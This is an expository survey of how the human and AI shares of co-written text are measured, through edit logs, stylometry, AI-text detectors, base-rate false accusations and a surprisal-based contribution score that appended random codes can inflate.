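| Rewrite as the opening of a letter to the council | You closed our library without consulting the thirty children who did their homework there. | "Nobody asked" became "without consulting"; "thirty" and the homework are new |

A tool that had to label the last sentence either human or AI would probably choose AI, since the agent supplied most of the words. That label would not show that the complaint was hers from the start, or single out the number thirty and the homework, which the agent added and she should check before she posts the letter. Tracking the origin of each character would have much the same weakness, because a log could not trace any characters in "without consulting" back to her draft.

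Reactant's check would not catch an agent that listed "without consulting" as an addition instead of a rewording, because the list would still reproduce the final text. Xiao acknowledges that these links are the agent's own declarations. The software also records very little about what the writer does herself, compared with what she delegates to an agent. The history of Xiao's introduction, written partly with Reactant, contains 62 versions. Of these, 38 came from requests to an agent and 23 from changes made outside the system, which could have been typing or pasting.

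Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for more than four months, with at least 100 transactions each. One of them found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to a vague instruction the student had given the agent. The same instruction had also led the agent to change another file. One of Xiao's reasons for keeping such records is that people misremember who wrote what. The colleagues' reports are encouraging, but all three were experienced academics who knew the inventor, and nobody compared Reactant with an ordinary chat assistant.

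### What a certificate proves

A valid signature on a Humanly certificate proves that the server issued the protected fields and that nobody has altered them. If the verifier trusts the server, the certificate is also good evidence of when text arrived in the editor, whether someone pasted it, and what the built-in assistant contributed. A writer whose polished or translated prose has aroused suspicion could use the certificate to show how the text developed.

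The log does not prove that the writer composed the text. If she retypes an essay from her phone, the log records it as her typing, as any keystroke log would, and the typing detector may correctly conclude that a person was at the keyboard. Zhu and colleagues add that she could dictate outside text or pass it through another device. The log shows when she left the page but not where she went, so it records checking a dictionary and consulting a chatbot in the same way.

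### Surveillance and fair use

A more detailed record is more useful to an honest writer, but it also intrudes more on every writer's privacy, because a replay exposes false starts, clumsy first sentences and long pauses that a student would not choose to show. Zhu and colleagues warn against letting such recording become routine surveillance, and say that writers should know who can see the recording and how long it will be kept.

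A lighter record might be enough for some purposes. Davalos and Zhang argue that software could flag delegation from the size and timing of changes, without storing their content, even if it saved only every 45 seconds. They tested records this coarse on programming but not on essays.

Davalos and Zhang note that first- and second-language writers also differ in their pauses and typing bursts, which are among the features their classifier uses. A student who pauses more often to search for English words may produce a record closer to the pattern the classifier associates with delegation. An instructor who compared her with the class average could mistake her extra effort for evidence of cheating.

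Davalos and Zhang set four conditions for using these records in teaching:

1. **Disclosure.** Tell students in advance, in plain language, what the software logs.
2. **Shared evidence.** Let students see the same timeline as their instructors.
3. **Conversation before verdict.** Use a flag to start a discussion, never to settle a case.
4. **Audit.** Measure false-positive rates for different groups of writers before using the system.

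The commercial tools meet some of these conditions. According to Turnitin, a banner in Clarity tells students that instructors will see their entire chat history. But students can see the Writing Report only if the instructor selects that option when creating the assignment, according to another Turnitin page. Grammarly shows the writer and the teacher the same report. An audit takes more work. Humanly's seventeen human sessions, for example, are far too few to compare first- and second-language writers.

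Talking with the student matters because a student who pasted 900 words at once may be able to open the file where she drafted them and explain how she wrote them.

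## Stylometry and detectors on texts of mixed origin

An editor or a conference chair usually receives a finished text with no log or certificate, so attributing it means working from the wording. Scholars did this for disputed novels and letters long before language models existed. They mostly counted common words such as "the" and "but", which a writer tends to use at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject.

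### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows published a classic measure of this kind, Delta, in 2002. It compares a disputed text *D* with a sample by each candidate author *A*:

1. Choose the *n* most frequent words in a collection of texts, often a hundred or more.
2. For each word *w*, calculate its mean frequency μ<sub>*w*</sub> across the collection and its standard deviation σ<sub>*w*</sub>, which measures how much the frequency varies between texts.
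3. Standardise the word's frequency *f<sub>w</sub>* in each text *T*, so that very common words do not dominate: *z<sub>w</sub>*(*T*) = (*f<sub>w</sub>*(*T*) − μ<sub>*w*</sub>) / σ<sub>*w*</sub>
4. Average the absolute differences between the two texts: Δ(*D*, *A*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*z<sub>w</sub>*(*D*) − *z<sub>w</sub>*(*A*)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. The invented example below uses only three words and gives their frequencies per 1,000 words, with standardised values in brackets.

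| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 52 (−1.0) | 56 (−0.5) | 64 (+0.5) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 25 (−1.0) | 35 (+1.0) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 7 (+1.0) | 4 (−0.5) |

Anna's Delta is (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33, and Ben's is (1.5 + 2.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.83, so the method picks Anna.

The samples have to be long because word frequencies in short texts are mostly noise. In a 200-word paragraph, one extra "but" raises the word's rate by 5 per 1,000, or 2.5 standard deviations. In a 10,000-word sample, it raises the rate by only 0.05 standard deviations. The method also needs a known sample of each candidate's writing, preferably in the same genre, and it always returns one of the candidates, even if none of them wrote the text.

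Delta can attribute a text with two authors to someone who wrote none of it. If Anna and Ben each wrote half of a text at their usual rates, the text would be 0.75 from both of them. A third candidate whose habits matched the averages in the table would be only 0.08 away, so Delta would attribute the text to that candidate.

Testing each part separately would help if the parts were long. But in co-writing, the author can change from one sentence to the next. Such short segments offer few clues to style, as Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) note of the CoAuthor sessions in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*.

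### Generated text has a recognisable style

An AI detector classifies a text as human or AI instead of choosing from a list of candidate authors. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 stylistic features in about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts generated by eight open models. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary, about two standard deviations above the human average. They also had higher entropy, meaning that word use was spread more evenly across that vocabulary.

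A simple classifier using the 14 features was right 92% of the time. Its accuracy was lower on GPT-OSS 120B (79%), one of the eight models, and on Gemini-3-Flash (82%) and GPT-5.4-mini (79%), so some recent models are evidently harder to recognise this way. These figures are for texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

### Labels for sentences and words

Early detectors gave one verdict per document, which is no use for an essay in which a student wrote the argument and a model wrote the introduction. *SeqXGPT* (2023) labels each sentence instead. Its training documents each combined sentences from two sources, a person and a model, and it works from the probabilities that language models assign to the words. It did well on its own test set but much worse on a harder one, described next. (Other researchers have tried to turn such probabilities into a score for the human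 share of a text.)

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) labeled authorship word by word in *HACo-Det*. They took 11,200 human texts (news, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles) and had one of four models paraphrase selected passages, about four per text. The texts averaged nearly 4,000 words, of which models had rewritten 36%. Within a rewritten passage, a word counts as the model's unless it appeared in the original passage in the same tense.

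If a model rewrites "The mayor cancelled the parade because of rain" as "Because of rain, the mayor called off the parade," the dataset attributes only "called" and "off" to the model and the other seven words to the human. At the sentence level, however, it labels the whole sentence as machine-written.

Su and colleagues trained or tuned seven kinds of detector on part of the dataset and tested them on the rest. The best was DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify words. Its F1 score was 0.831 for words and 0.966 for sentences. SeqXGPT scored 0.513 and 0.674, compared with 0.433 and 0.497 for random guessing. Detectors that relied only on word probabilities did little better than chance.

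DeBERTa estimated the proportion of machine-written words in a document more reliably than it classified individual words. Its estimates were off by an average of only 1.84 percentage points, because human words misclassified as machine-written can offset machine-written words misclassified as human. Its scores fell substantially when Su and colleagues trained it on their dataset and tested it on SeqXGPT's, or the reverse, because models had contributed to the texts in the two datasets in different ways. A teacher will rarely know how a student used a model, so DeBERTa's score on real essays could be well below 0.831.

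### Measuring the extent of editing

Labelling each word as human or AI makes sense when a person wrote one paragraph and a model wrote the next, but much less sense when a model paraphrased a person's entire paragraph. Even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, the content would still come from the person.

For this reason, *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) predicts how heavily a model edited a text, on a scale from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI-generated). The researchers started with human reviews, stories, news and educational articles from before 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts, following instructions from a list of 303, and also wrote new texts to match them. The training set had 60,000 examples.

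To give each edited text a target score, the researchers compared it with its original. They converted the original *x* and the edited version *y* into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured the distance between them:

Δ(*x*, *y*) = 1 − cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*y*))

Here *e* is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so identical texts score 0. EditLens learns to predict this distance from the edited text *y* alone, without access to the original.

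EditLens was 90.2% accurate at sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, compared with 74.7% for the commercial detector GPTZero. Its F1 score fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, which were not in its training data, and to 0.850 on texts from a model it was not trained on. When professional editors revised AI text by hand, EditLens's estimate of AI involvement correctly fell in 89% of cases. Three of the four EditLens researchers work at least partly for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors, so outside tests are particularly useful.

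Shan and colleagues had three open models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, then compared a smaller, public version of EditLens with their 14 style features. The table gives the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Distinction | Style features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
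| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The style features had trouble with the last distinction because edited text does not look like a weaker version of generated text. Generated text has more varied words and higher entropy, but editing increased word variety only slightly and lowered entropy. The clearest effect of editing was a fall in the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs. This fall was very consistent when the researchers compared each text with its original, but a detector has no original to compare with. EditLens did well here, though it had some advantage because the editing instructions came from its developers' own list.

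Very different kinds of editing can produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of the editing, *Q*, from its intensity, *M*, and multiplies them to get the overall magnitude, *S*. *S* would be 0.18 if a model heavily rewrote a fifth of an essay (*Q* = 0.2, *M* = 0.9) or lightly edited nearly all of it (*Q* = 0.9, *M* = 0.2). A teacher would probably want to ask about the first essay and ignore the second. MixDetect's overall scores correlate closely with those of EditLens (0.91–0.94), and its word-level scores show where the editing was.

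None of these scores measures whether the editing changed a text's argument. A model could rephrase every sentence of an essay without changing its argument, or reverse the argument by inserting one "not".

### The PAN competitions

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, tests many detectors on the same texts. In 2025 it asked teams to sort texts into six categories:

- written by a person
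- written by a person, then polished by a model
- written by a model, then disguised by a model as human writing
- begun by a person and continued by a model
- a mixture of human and machine passages
- written by a model, then edited by a person

The dataset contained more than half a million texts, including the CoAuthor sessions. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, the best system had an average F1 score of 0.65 across the six categories and classified 74% of the texts correctly. The organisers' baseline scored 0.61 on the development data but 0.48 on the test data, which came from different collections. The best system that year scored 0.99 on the simpler task of deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text. That score uses a different measure from the 0.65, but the gap is far too large for the difference in measures to explain.

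PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) returned to the simpler question, but made the task harder by telling the models to imitate a particular person's style. It therefore has little bearing on co-written text, and PAN's most recent scores for such text are still those from 2025.

### False accusations when AI use is rare

Even a detector that is usually right can produce mostly false accusations if few of the texts it checks are by AI. For the 2026 competition, PAN published sample results for a simple baseline detector. It correctly flagged 2,285 of 2,312 AI texts, or 98.8%, and wrongly flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts, or 5.2%. Only 3% of its flags were wrong, but nearly two-thirds of the texts were by AI, a share that would be very unusual in a class.

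Let π be the proportion of texts that are by AI, *t* the proportion of AI texts that the detector catches, and *f* the proportion of human texts that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged text really is by AI is:

P(AI | flag) = π*t* / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*]

The next table applies the baseline's error rates to 1,000 essays.

| Essays by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Proportion of flags that are false |
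|---|---|---|---|
| 64% (as in PAN's data) | 637 | 18 | 3% |
| 20% | 198 | 41 | 17% |
| 5% | 49 | 49 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 51 | 84% |

Every row uses the same detector. If AI wrote 5% of the essays, a flagged essay is no more likely to be by AI than by a student, and the false flags harm students who did nothing wrong.

A better detector helps, but if its false-positive rate were 1% and AI wrote 5% of essays, about one flag in six would still be false. A university that checks 40,000 essays a year would make 380 false accusations. A student who wrote 40 essays without AI over her degree would have a 33% chance of at least one, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misclassifies a student's style once is likely to do so again. Most students would then face a lower risk and a few a much higher one.

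These calculations also assume that every essay was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. If a course allows students to polish their drafts with a model, the detector has to distinguish polished from generated work, and the PAN results suggest it will make more mistakes.

A teacher's impression is not a reliable check on the detector. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Those who received no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Those who received immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging when they were right, but teachers rarely find out for certain whether a suspicion was correct.

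### Estimates for a whole collection

The same detectors can give sound answers about large collections of text. To estimate what proportion of pages are by AI, nobody needs to know which pages the detector got wrong, only how often it goes wrong. If it flags a proportion *q* of the collection, then *q* = π*t* + (1 − π)*f*, and therefore:

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a public version of EditLens on 490,000 English-language webpages for the Pew Research Center. EditLens flagged 10% of the 10,000 pages collected in July 2026. It also flagged about 1% of the pages collected in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all of those flags must have been false, so that 1% is an estimate of *f*. With *q* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.01, π is between 9% and 11% for any *t* between 0.8 and 1.

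About 90 of the roughly 1,000 flagged pages from July would be human work. Excluding them would be a small correction to the total, but the owner of any one of them could fairly object to being called a user of AI.

Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors, both made by Pangram, agreed on 96% of these pages, so they disagreed on about 2,500, but their overall percentages were fairly close. Pew advises against treating the result for any single page as definitive.

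Such an estimate depends on the error rate *f* staying the same, which matters most when the change is small. On .com sites, the flagged proportion rose from 1.1% in early 2021 to 9.4% in early 2026, far too much for a change in *f* to explain. On .edu sites, it rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, or from about 11 pages to 16 in samples of under 2,000, which could easily be chance or error.

The sample also has to represent the collection. Pew found signs of AI in 35% of the July pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages have a date, and those pages may not be typical. Pew counted substantial editing by AI as well as writing, so its figures don't measure how many pages had a human author who used a model for polish.

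### Who contributed the insight

All these methods concern wording. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari et al., 2026) tries to infer who contributed the ideas in peer reviews of scientific papers. It defines an insight as the point a sentence makes about the reviewed paper, such as a criticism or a recommendation, regardless of its wording. The labels are human, AI and hybrid, where hybrid means that a person supplied part of the point and a model added something substantial.

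Their dataset, InsightTrace, starts with 4,057 papers and 12,660 human reviews, mostly for a machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2021, before reviewers could easily have used a chatbot. GPT-4o, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced three more kinds of review. The percentages here are for GPT-4o. Some rows add up to less than 100% because the researchers left out judgments they could not read.

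| Kind of review | What the model received | Human | Hybrid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (no model) | 100% | – | – |
| Polished | The human review | 90.6% | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| Expanded | The paper and 3–5 criticisms copied from the human review | 26.8% | 68.8% | 4.5% |
| AI | The paper only | – | – | 100% |

For the polished and expanded reviews, GPT-4o labeled each sentence by comparing it with the material the person had supplied. The label was human if the sentence's point followed entirely from that material, hybrid if it followed partly, and AI if it did not follow at all. The labels are therefore a model's judgments, in some cases about reviews it had written itself.

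The polished reviews are the clearest case of wording and insight coming from different sources. A model rewrote the sentences, so a perfect detector of AI wording would flag them, but about nine in ten made a point that came from the human reviewer. Journals that allow reviewers to use a model for language but not for judgment need to distinguish these reviews from fully AI-generated ones.

Zou and colleagues built InsightShield, a detector that takes as input a sentence, the sentences on either side and the paper. They first trained it to predict both who wrote the sentence and who contributed the insight. To stop it from using style as a shortcut, they added a second stage that penalised it for keeping information the first-stage predictors could use, while a new predictor still had to identify the source of the insight.

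They tested InsightShield on the original sentences and on two rewritten versions. The first removed marks of style, such as hedges and "I". The second reduced each sentence to a plain statement, so that "The authors should add ablations" became "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." (An ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributes.) The table compares InsightShield's F1 scores, out of 100, with those of RACE, a detector from *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues) that distinguishes a text's creator from its editor.

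| Reviews by | InsightShield: original | Style removed | Plain statements | RACE: original | Plain statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.6 | 79.2 | 67.2 | 85.7 | 65.9 |
| Gemini | 92.8 | 78.1 | 66.3 | 90.4 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek | 92.2 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 88.7 | 54.6 |

Much of the apparent success on the original sentences thus came from style. The scores for plain statements are still well above the 40 or so that a detector would get on the GPT-4o test by always answering "human", but they are probably too high, because the researchers rewrote only the model's sentences. A detector could recognise the human reviewers' own sentences, which made up a quarter of the GPT-4o test, by their untouched style. Only 2% of the sentences in the Gemini test were hybrid, so it hardly covers joint work.

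InsightShield also relied heavily on the neighbouring sentences. It scored 0.96 out of 1 when both neighbours had the same label and 0.53 when their labels differed. Replacing the neighbours with sentences from an unrelated review made almost no difference if the labels matched, but reduced the score to 0.32 if they did not. The detector was evidently identifying who had contributed the surrounding points and giving the sentence the same label. That works for a review with a single source but fails where a person and a model take turns, which is when people would most want to know who contributed each point.

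Some evidence of origin does survive rewording, because people and models drew on different sources. GPT-4o sorted the insights by the information they required:

| Source of the insight | Human | Hybrid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic to the field, needing no access to the paper | 18.0% | 29.8% | 44.5% |
| Stated in the paper | 21.9% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Inferred from evidence in the paper | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
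| Outside knowledge, such as earlier research | 28.0% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| The reviewer's own judgment or experience | 28.9% | 25.3% | 11.1% |

A reviewer who points out that someone proved the same theorem in 2009 is using knowledge that is not in the paper, and rephrasing the comment doesn't remove that knowledge. In a set with equal numbers of human and AI insights, about 91% of those that needed outside knowledge would be human. An insight that is generic or already stated in the paper is much weaker evidence of AI origin. About a third of such insights would be human, since people make obvious points too. The gap may be narrower for current assistants that search the literature, because the models in this experiment worked from the paper alone.

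InsightTrace has no reviews in which a person put a model's criticism in their own words. Zou and colleagues left them out because reliable examples are hard to collect. Reviewers who know that someone will examine their edits may edit differently, and real conferences seldom record where a reviewer's points came from.

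## A score for the human share, and why it failed

A chat transcript shows what a writer asked the model for, which the finished text does not. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (posted in 2024, published in 2026), Xie, Qi and colleagues used this evidence to score the human share. They reasoned that if a person's prompt makes the finished text easy to predict, the person must have supplied much of its content. But Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that anyone can raise the score by asking the model to copy a few meaningless codes.

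### Surprisal with and without the prompt

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word), so less probable tokens have higher surprisal. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum over its tokens.

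Let *x* be the person's input, such as a prompt or a draft, and *y* the finished text. An evaluator, which is simply a language model that calculates probabilities, processes *y* twice. *I*(*y*) is the surprisal of the text without the input, and *I*(*y* | *x*) is its surprisal with the input. The score is the fraction of the surprisal that the input explains:

φ(*x*, *y*) = [*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)] / *I*(*y*) = 1 − *I*(*y* | *x*) / *I*(*y*)

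Suppose a text has 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it. The prompt explains 60 of the 100 nats, so the score is 0.6, which Xie and colleagues would read as a human contribution of 60%. A drop of 60 nats means the prompt made this exact wording *e*<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>26</sup>, times as probable. The score can also be negative, because a text that doesn't follow the prompt can be less probable with the prompt than without it.

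Someone who has only the finished text cannot calculate *I*(*y* | *x*). For this case, Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human contribution that could have produced the text. They assume that each token would have a fixed surprisal *b* under a plausible prompt, and compare *b* with the text's average surprisal per token, *s̄*, without a prompt:

φ̂(*y*) = 1 − *b* / *s̄*

For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, *b* is 0.55 nats. A text that averages 1.1 nats per token would score 0.5.

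### The evidence for the score

Xie and colleagues compared texts that a model produced from four kinds of input: a complete draft to polish, a summary, a title, and a subject alone. The score fell in that order, as it should. It also matched 96% of people's judgments about pairs of texts, and it remained reliable when the model was prompted to use rare words or imitate human style.

When Amin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 news items, the average scores were 0.85 for a draft, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject. The scores were in this order for 23 of the 30 items.

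A score of 0.49 for naming a subject seems generous. Sharma and colleagues trace the problem to the baseline. Without a prompt, the evaluator has no indication that the text will be a news article or what it will be about, so even a minimal request explains a good deal. In the test by Amin and colleagues, the request also gave a word limit and told the model to start with "News:". Sharma and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with what a model would write from the task description alone.

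The ordering is also weak evidence because it doesn't separate the amount of text a person supplies from the ideas she contributes. A person who supplies a draft gives the evaluator more text to predict from than a person who supplies a title, and she also contributes more facts and arguments. Both increase together across the four conditions, so a score that measured only the amount of text would produce the same ordering. To find out which one the score measures, researchers had to change one and hold the other fixed.

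### Eight meaningless codes

Amin and colleagues did this with invented identifiers such as "PX-7A9-A11", "Virelia-C22D8" and "244.6 ms". A program generated them without reference to the article, so they add no event, claim or argument to a news story. The researchers used 300 news items and seven models from six families, with 3.8 billion to 753 billion parameters. Each model wrote an article from every headline, for a total of 2,100 articles, and later evaluated its own articles.

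In the most tightly controlled test, they appended a line containing eight codes to each finished article. They then scored the resulting text three times, changing only the request that the evaluator received. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, whose articles scored 0.55 before the researchers added anything:

| Request given to the evaluator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Headline and the same eight codes | 0.68 |
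| Headline and eight different codes of the same kinds | 0.43 |
| Headline only | 0.17 |

Every word of the text is the same in all three rows. Across the seven models, including the matching codes in the request raised the average score by 32–51 points on a 100-point scale, and raised the score of each of the 2,100 texts. Including different codes of the same kinds produced part of this gain, because they made the format of the line predictable. Scores were still 16–29 points higher with the matching codes, and this difference comes purely from copying. Repeating the test with three models and 200 scientific abstracts gave similar results.

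The score is supposed to depend on the prompt, so it arguably should fall when someone withholds part of it. But the score also failed when the evaluator had the full prompt. Amin and colleagues put the codes in the original request and told the models to work them into the article. The resulting articles scored 13–27 points higher than articles written from the headline alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.75, above the 0.71 for articles written from a summary of the key ideas. By this measure, a person who supplied a headline and eight random strings contributed more than one who supplied the key ideas.

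In practice, the person scoring a text may also lack part of the prompt. A company that runs a chatbot may log everything the model received, including hidden instructions and templates, while a teacher sees only what the student typed. When Amin and colleagues rescored the articles without the codes in the request, the average scores fell by 0.51–0.84. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average fell from 0.85 with the full prompt to 0.15 with only the visible request. The company would therefore credit the student with most of the article, while the teacher would credit the model.

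The estimate that uses no prompt failed as well. Appending the eight codes raised it for all 300 of Llama-3.1-8B's articles, from an average of 0.36 to 0.68.

This is a clumsy way to cheat, because a reader would wonder what "PX-7A9-A11" was doing in a news story. Amin and colleagues also tried less obvious changes on 60 articles and found that requiring two particular words raised the score by only about 3 points. Their experiment shows that the score can rise a lot without any change in the person's contribution to the story, which is enough to undermine it as a measure of that contribution. It does not show that students could secretly inflate their scores.

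### Why rare strings count for so much

The explanation follows from the formula. Divide a text into parts, numbered by *k*. Let *S<sub>k</sub>* be the surprisal of a part without the prompt and *T<sub>k</sub>* its surprisal with the prompt, in both cases given the text that precedes it. The surprisal of the whole text is the sum over its parts, so:

φ = Σ (*S<sub>k</sub>* − *T<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ *S<sub>k</sub>*

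Each part also has a score of its own, φ<sub>*k*</sub> = 1 − *T<sub>k</sub>* / *S<sub>k</sub>*, and a share of the total surprisal, *w<sub>k</sub>* = *S<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *S<sub>k</sub>*. Multiplying the two gives (*S<sub>k</sub>* − *T<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ *S<sub>k</sub>*, which is exactly what the part adds to the total. Therefore:

φ = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* φ<sub>*k*</sub>

A text's score is therefore the average of its parts' scores, weighted by their surprisal. In an example from Amin and colleagues, an article with 400 nats of surprisal scores 0.40, and a line of codes with 100 nats scores 0.95 because the prompt contains the codes.

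| Part | Nats without the prompt | Nats with the prompt | Nats explained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 400 | 240 | 160 | 0.40 |
| Codes | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Whole text | 500 | 245 | 255 | 0.51 |

The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51. One line of codes has raised the score by 11 points.

Random strings have a large weight because the rest of the text doesn't help predict them. Each of the six characters after "PX" in "PX-7A9-A11" could be any of the sixteen digits and letters from 0 to F. Even if a model predicted the format perfectly, each character would add ln 16, or 2.8 nats, for a total of nearly 17 nats. Fluent machine prose has about one nat per token, so the code weighs as much as a sentence. When surprisal was measured with Llama-3.1-8B, the eight codes accounted for about half of the total in an article of roughly 200 words.

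The formula also shows who benefits from the codes. Adding a part pulls the average towards that part's own score, so codes that score 0.84 will raise a text that scores 0.5 and do nothing for one that already scores 0.84. Amin and colleagues found this pattern when they appended the same codes to Llama-3.1-8B's articles from the four kinds of input:

| Person's input | Score without codes | With codes, evaluator has them | With codes, evaluator lacks them |
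|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Summary | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Title | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Subject | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The people who contributed least gain the most. The last column shows the opposite danger. If a publisher's template added reference numbers to an article and the evaluator did not have the template, someone who wrote a complete draft would score about the same as someone who only named a subject. With three of the seven models, appending the line lowered the article's score even when the evaluator had the codes, as the formula predicts when the line's own score is below the article's.

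Changes to the wording can also move the score the wrong way. When Amin and colleagues replaced up to two words near the end of an article with rarer synonyms, the score fell by 5–6 points, because the new words were not predictable from the prompt. If a writer made these replacements herself after the model had finished, she would have contributed more, but an evaluator with only her original prompt would give her a lower score. The estimate that uses no prompt rose for nearly all of the same edited articles, so her editing would raise one version of the score and lower the other.

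The weighting can undervalue ideas for a similar reason. When a woman tells a model to argue against a new stadium instead of for it, she decides the stance of the whole article. But if the model can write predictable prose on either side, her instruction may account for only a few nats, and the two-word name of the street where the stadium would stand could account for as many.

### Comparing the content with what a model would write

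Sharma and colleagues try to avoid both the weak baseline and the sensitivity to wording. Their method, Value Over Language Model, compares an article's content with what a model would produce from the headline alone. For news, it works as follows:

1. Have a model write a reference article from the headline.
2. Reduce each article to a list of facts, recording the subject, action and object of each, along with any number, date or quotation.
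3. Have the model write new articles from the headline and the facts, and calculate the surprisal of these new articles given only the headline.
4. Delete facts and repeat step 3 until the articles rebuilt from the original's facts are no more surprising than those rebuilt from the reference's.

The score is the fraction of the original's facts that had to be removed. The evaluator never scores the writer's own sentences, so having a model rephrase them should change the score little. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Sharma and colleagues found a median score of 0.7 for 100 human news articles and 0.0 for articles that the same model had written from their headlines. Human articles that the model had condensed and rewritten, or translated into German or Korean and back, scored close to the originals.

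Style still had some effect on the score. Text written by another model or disguised by a paraphrasing program scored above zero, even though no person had added anything. Stricter rules for extracting facts reduced the score gap between disguised and ordinary machine text by 72%.

Invented codes would probably distort this score less, because each would count as one fact however improbable it was. If eight of the forty facts in a machine-written article were codes, deleting those eight might be enough, which would give a score of about 0.2. But a false and surprising detail would still count as much as a true one that a reporter had spent a week confirming.

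The score would also give a person little credit for an idea that a model would have had too, such as a common argument that a student worked out for herself. School essays scored lower than news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer obscure facts. The researchers warn against treating a high or low score as proof of authorship or using it to penalise anyone.

### What a transcript cannot settle

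Even a perfect measure of how a prompt shaped a text would not show who wrote the prompt. Amin and colleagues describe two ways to arrive at the same transcript and finished text. In one, a person develops a set of claims and asks a model to polish them. In the other, the person pastes in claims and a request that both came from an earlier conversation with a model. The person contributed the ideas only in the first case.

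Suppose her true contribution is 0.8 in the first case and 0 in the second. A method that uses only the transcript must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0.8 is right for the first case and off by 0.8 for the second. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is off by 0.4 in both cases. In general, the two errors must add up to at least the distance between the two true values, so at least one error must be half that distance or more. Choosing the estimate at random does not help, because the same reasoning applies to the average errors.

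A stronger language model cannot remove this limit, because the transcript does not show who wrote the prompts. The model might learn that people usually write their own prompts, and so do well on average where that is true. But as with AI detectors, good average accuracy does not show that the result is right for a particular student. The bound describes the worst case, and how often transcript-only methods make errors this large depends on how often people paste in model-written prompts.

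They can easily do so without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) announced a tool that turns a user's short description of a task into a detailed prompt written by Claude. Retrieved documents and templates can also add text that the user did not write. An evaluator that treats the whole prompt as human input will count all of this text towards the user's share.

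The limit also applies to CoTrace, the software from Kim and colleagues that traces who introduced each requirement in a conversation. CoTrace counts requirements instead of nats, so rarity adds no weight to a string. It also detects some influence that a likelihood score misses, such as when a user adds a requirement after seeing the model's draft. But if the user pasted in a plan from another chatbot, the transcript would show her introducing every requirement in it. Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about one person's contribution need records of how the text came about, such as authenticated logs or revision histories.

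### Whether the codes are a contribution

In defense of the score, the person did supply the codes, and the codes are information in the technical sense used in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. But Weaver warned in his introduction to the theory, excerpted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, that "information must not be confused with meaning". Shannon's theory concerns how hard a message is to predict, so a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry equal amounts of information.

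The value of a code also depends on the task. In a laboratory protocol, a reagent's catalogue number could be the most important thing a person adds. Amin and colleagues accept this, and agree that the codes count if "contribution" means every bit of information in the prompt. But this definition would make the score useless for most of the purposes that motivated it. A teacher who asks how much of an essay is the student's own is not asking how many hard-to-guess characters the student typed. Xie and colleagues themselves cautioned that contributing information is different from creativity or authorship.

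Deleting codes and numbers before scoring would not solve the problem. A name, a quotation or a technical term can have the same effect, and a filter that removed them all would also remove a scientist's real measurements. Someone has to judge which details matter to the task, and they cannot do so from probabilities alone.

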